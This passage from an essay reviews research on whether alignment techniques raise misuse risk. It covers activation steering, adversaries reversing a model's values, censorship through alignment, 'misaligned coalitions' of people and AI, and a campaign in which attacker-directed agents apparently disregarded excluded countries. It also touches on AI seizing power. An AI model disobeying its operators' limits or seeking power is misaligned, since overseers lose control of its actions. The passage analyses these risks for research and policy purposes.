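Training on feedback usually aims to make a model harmless as well as helpful. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model never trained to be helpful or honest would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse. They also note that the developers of constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

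*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) supports the worry about internal changes with experiments. It tests whether researchers can strengthen or weaken traits such as refusal and sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity, and describes the technique as inherently dual use. It also warns that a change can damage abilities the researchers weren't checking. A malicious designer would face the same problem, so being able to alter a model doesn't mean being able to make it do whatever they want.

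*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues that better alignment may make models easier for adversaries to corrupt. To behave well, a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and an adversary may be able to exploit and reverse that distinction. The paper is concerned with adversaries who turn a system against the values its developers gave it, whereas Yum is concerned with operators who benefit because the system obeys them.

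The danger may come from a model's designers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. Refusals don't protect against this, because the censor can train the model to refuse requests it should answer. The paper still considers alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm, and recommends competition among models, better auditing and public education.

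Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, mainly because people can't carry out an elaborate plan with a system they can't steer. This argument is convincing for plans that need reliable, long-term control, but it applies less well to mass attacks, where an operator can make up for poor control by trying again. They look at only a few techniques and don't estimate how much the risk increases. Like Kirk-Giannini, they think alignment may still be worth pursuing if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than it raises the risk of misuse.

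### When misuse and misalignment run together

In *Reframing AGI threat models*, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI becomes more independent, misusing it increasingly means telling it to act on its own, so the person and the system cause the harm together. Ngo suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions" of people and AI systems that seek power illegitimately.

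In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker misused agents to break into other people's systems, but the agents also went into countries the attacker had excluded. If they disregarded the instruction, the campaign involved both misuse and disobedience. Distinguishing the two still helps in choosing a remedy, because better obedience would have kept the agents out of the excluded countries but would not have helped the victims elsewhere.

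Harm can also come from systems that each serve their own operator well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that aligned systems can form harmful groups. For example, pricing programs that raise rents for many landlords at once each do what their owner wants, but tenants pay more. Comparing two separate probabilities can easily leave out harms like this.

### The choice now

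When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first made their argument, they urged researchers to develop language agents instead of agents trained only by reward. People then built many language agents, largely because they were useful, but developers also used reward to train the models inside them. The world without language agents that Kirk-Giannini uses as a comparison is therefore no longer an option, and neither is a world in which agents get their goals only from written sentences.

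The choice of further changes matters because they affect the two risks differently, and some reduce both. The table shows whether each change would probably raise or lower each risk, but nobody has measured the size of these effects.

| Change | Risk of losing control | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that pursue stated goals more faithfully | Lower | Higher, especially from operators with one chance |
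| Plans and records that a provider can check | Lower | Lower for hosted models |
| Refusals that hold up when a model has tools | Little change | Lower unless the operator can retrain the model |
| Public release of a strong model's weights | Uncertain | Higher from weak actors, but less power for a few companies |
| Independent testing and clear legal liability | Lower | Lower |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for changes that reduce at least one of the two risks without worsening the other. They expect most of these to be social measures, such as slowing competitive races, checking customers' identities and holding companies liable for harm. Technical work on alignment more often involves a trade-off. This is a good reason to try the social measures first, although they can also fail if the malicious operator is a government.

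Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want researchers to include a short assessment of possible misuse in papers on techniques that do involve a trade-off. They also propose a research programme on methods that would prevent AI from seizing power but wouldn't give anyone fine control over its behaviour. Such methods would suit people who worry more about dictators than about unreliable products. Companies have less reason to adopt them, because customers pay for agents that do exactly what they ask.

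Developers could also hold back improvements in reliability to avoid helping criminals. But criminals can keep using the open-weight agents they already have, so honest users would lose the most. Holding back makes more sense for models strong enough to give a malicious operator something new, such as practical help with a biological weapon or the means to stay in power without anyone's cooperation.
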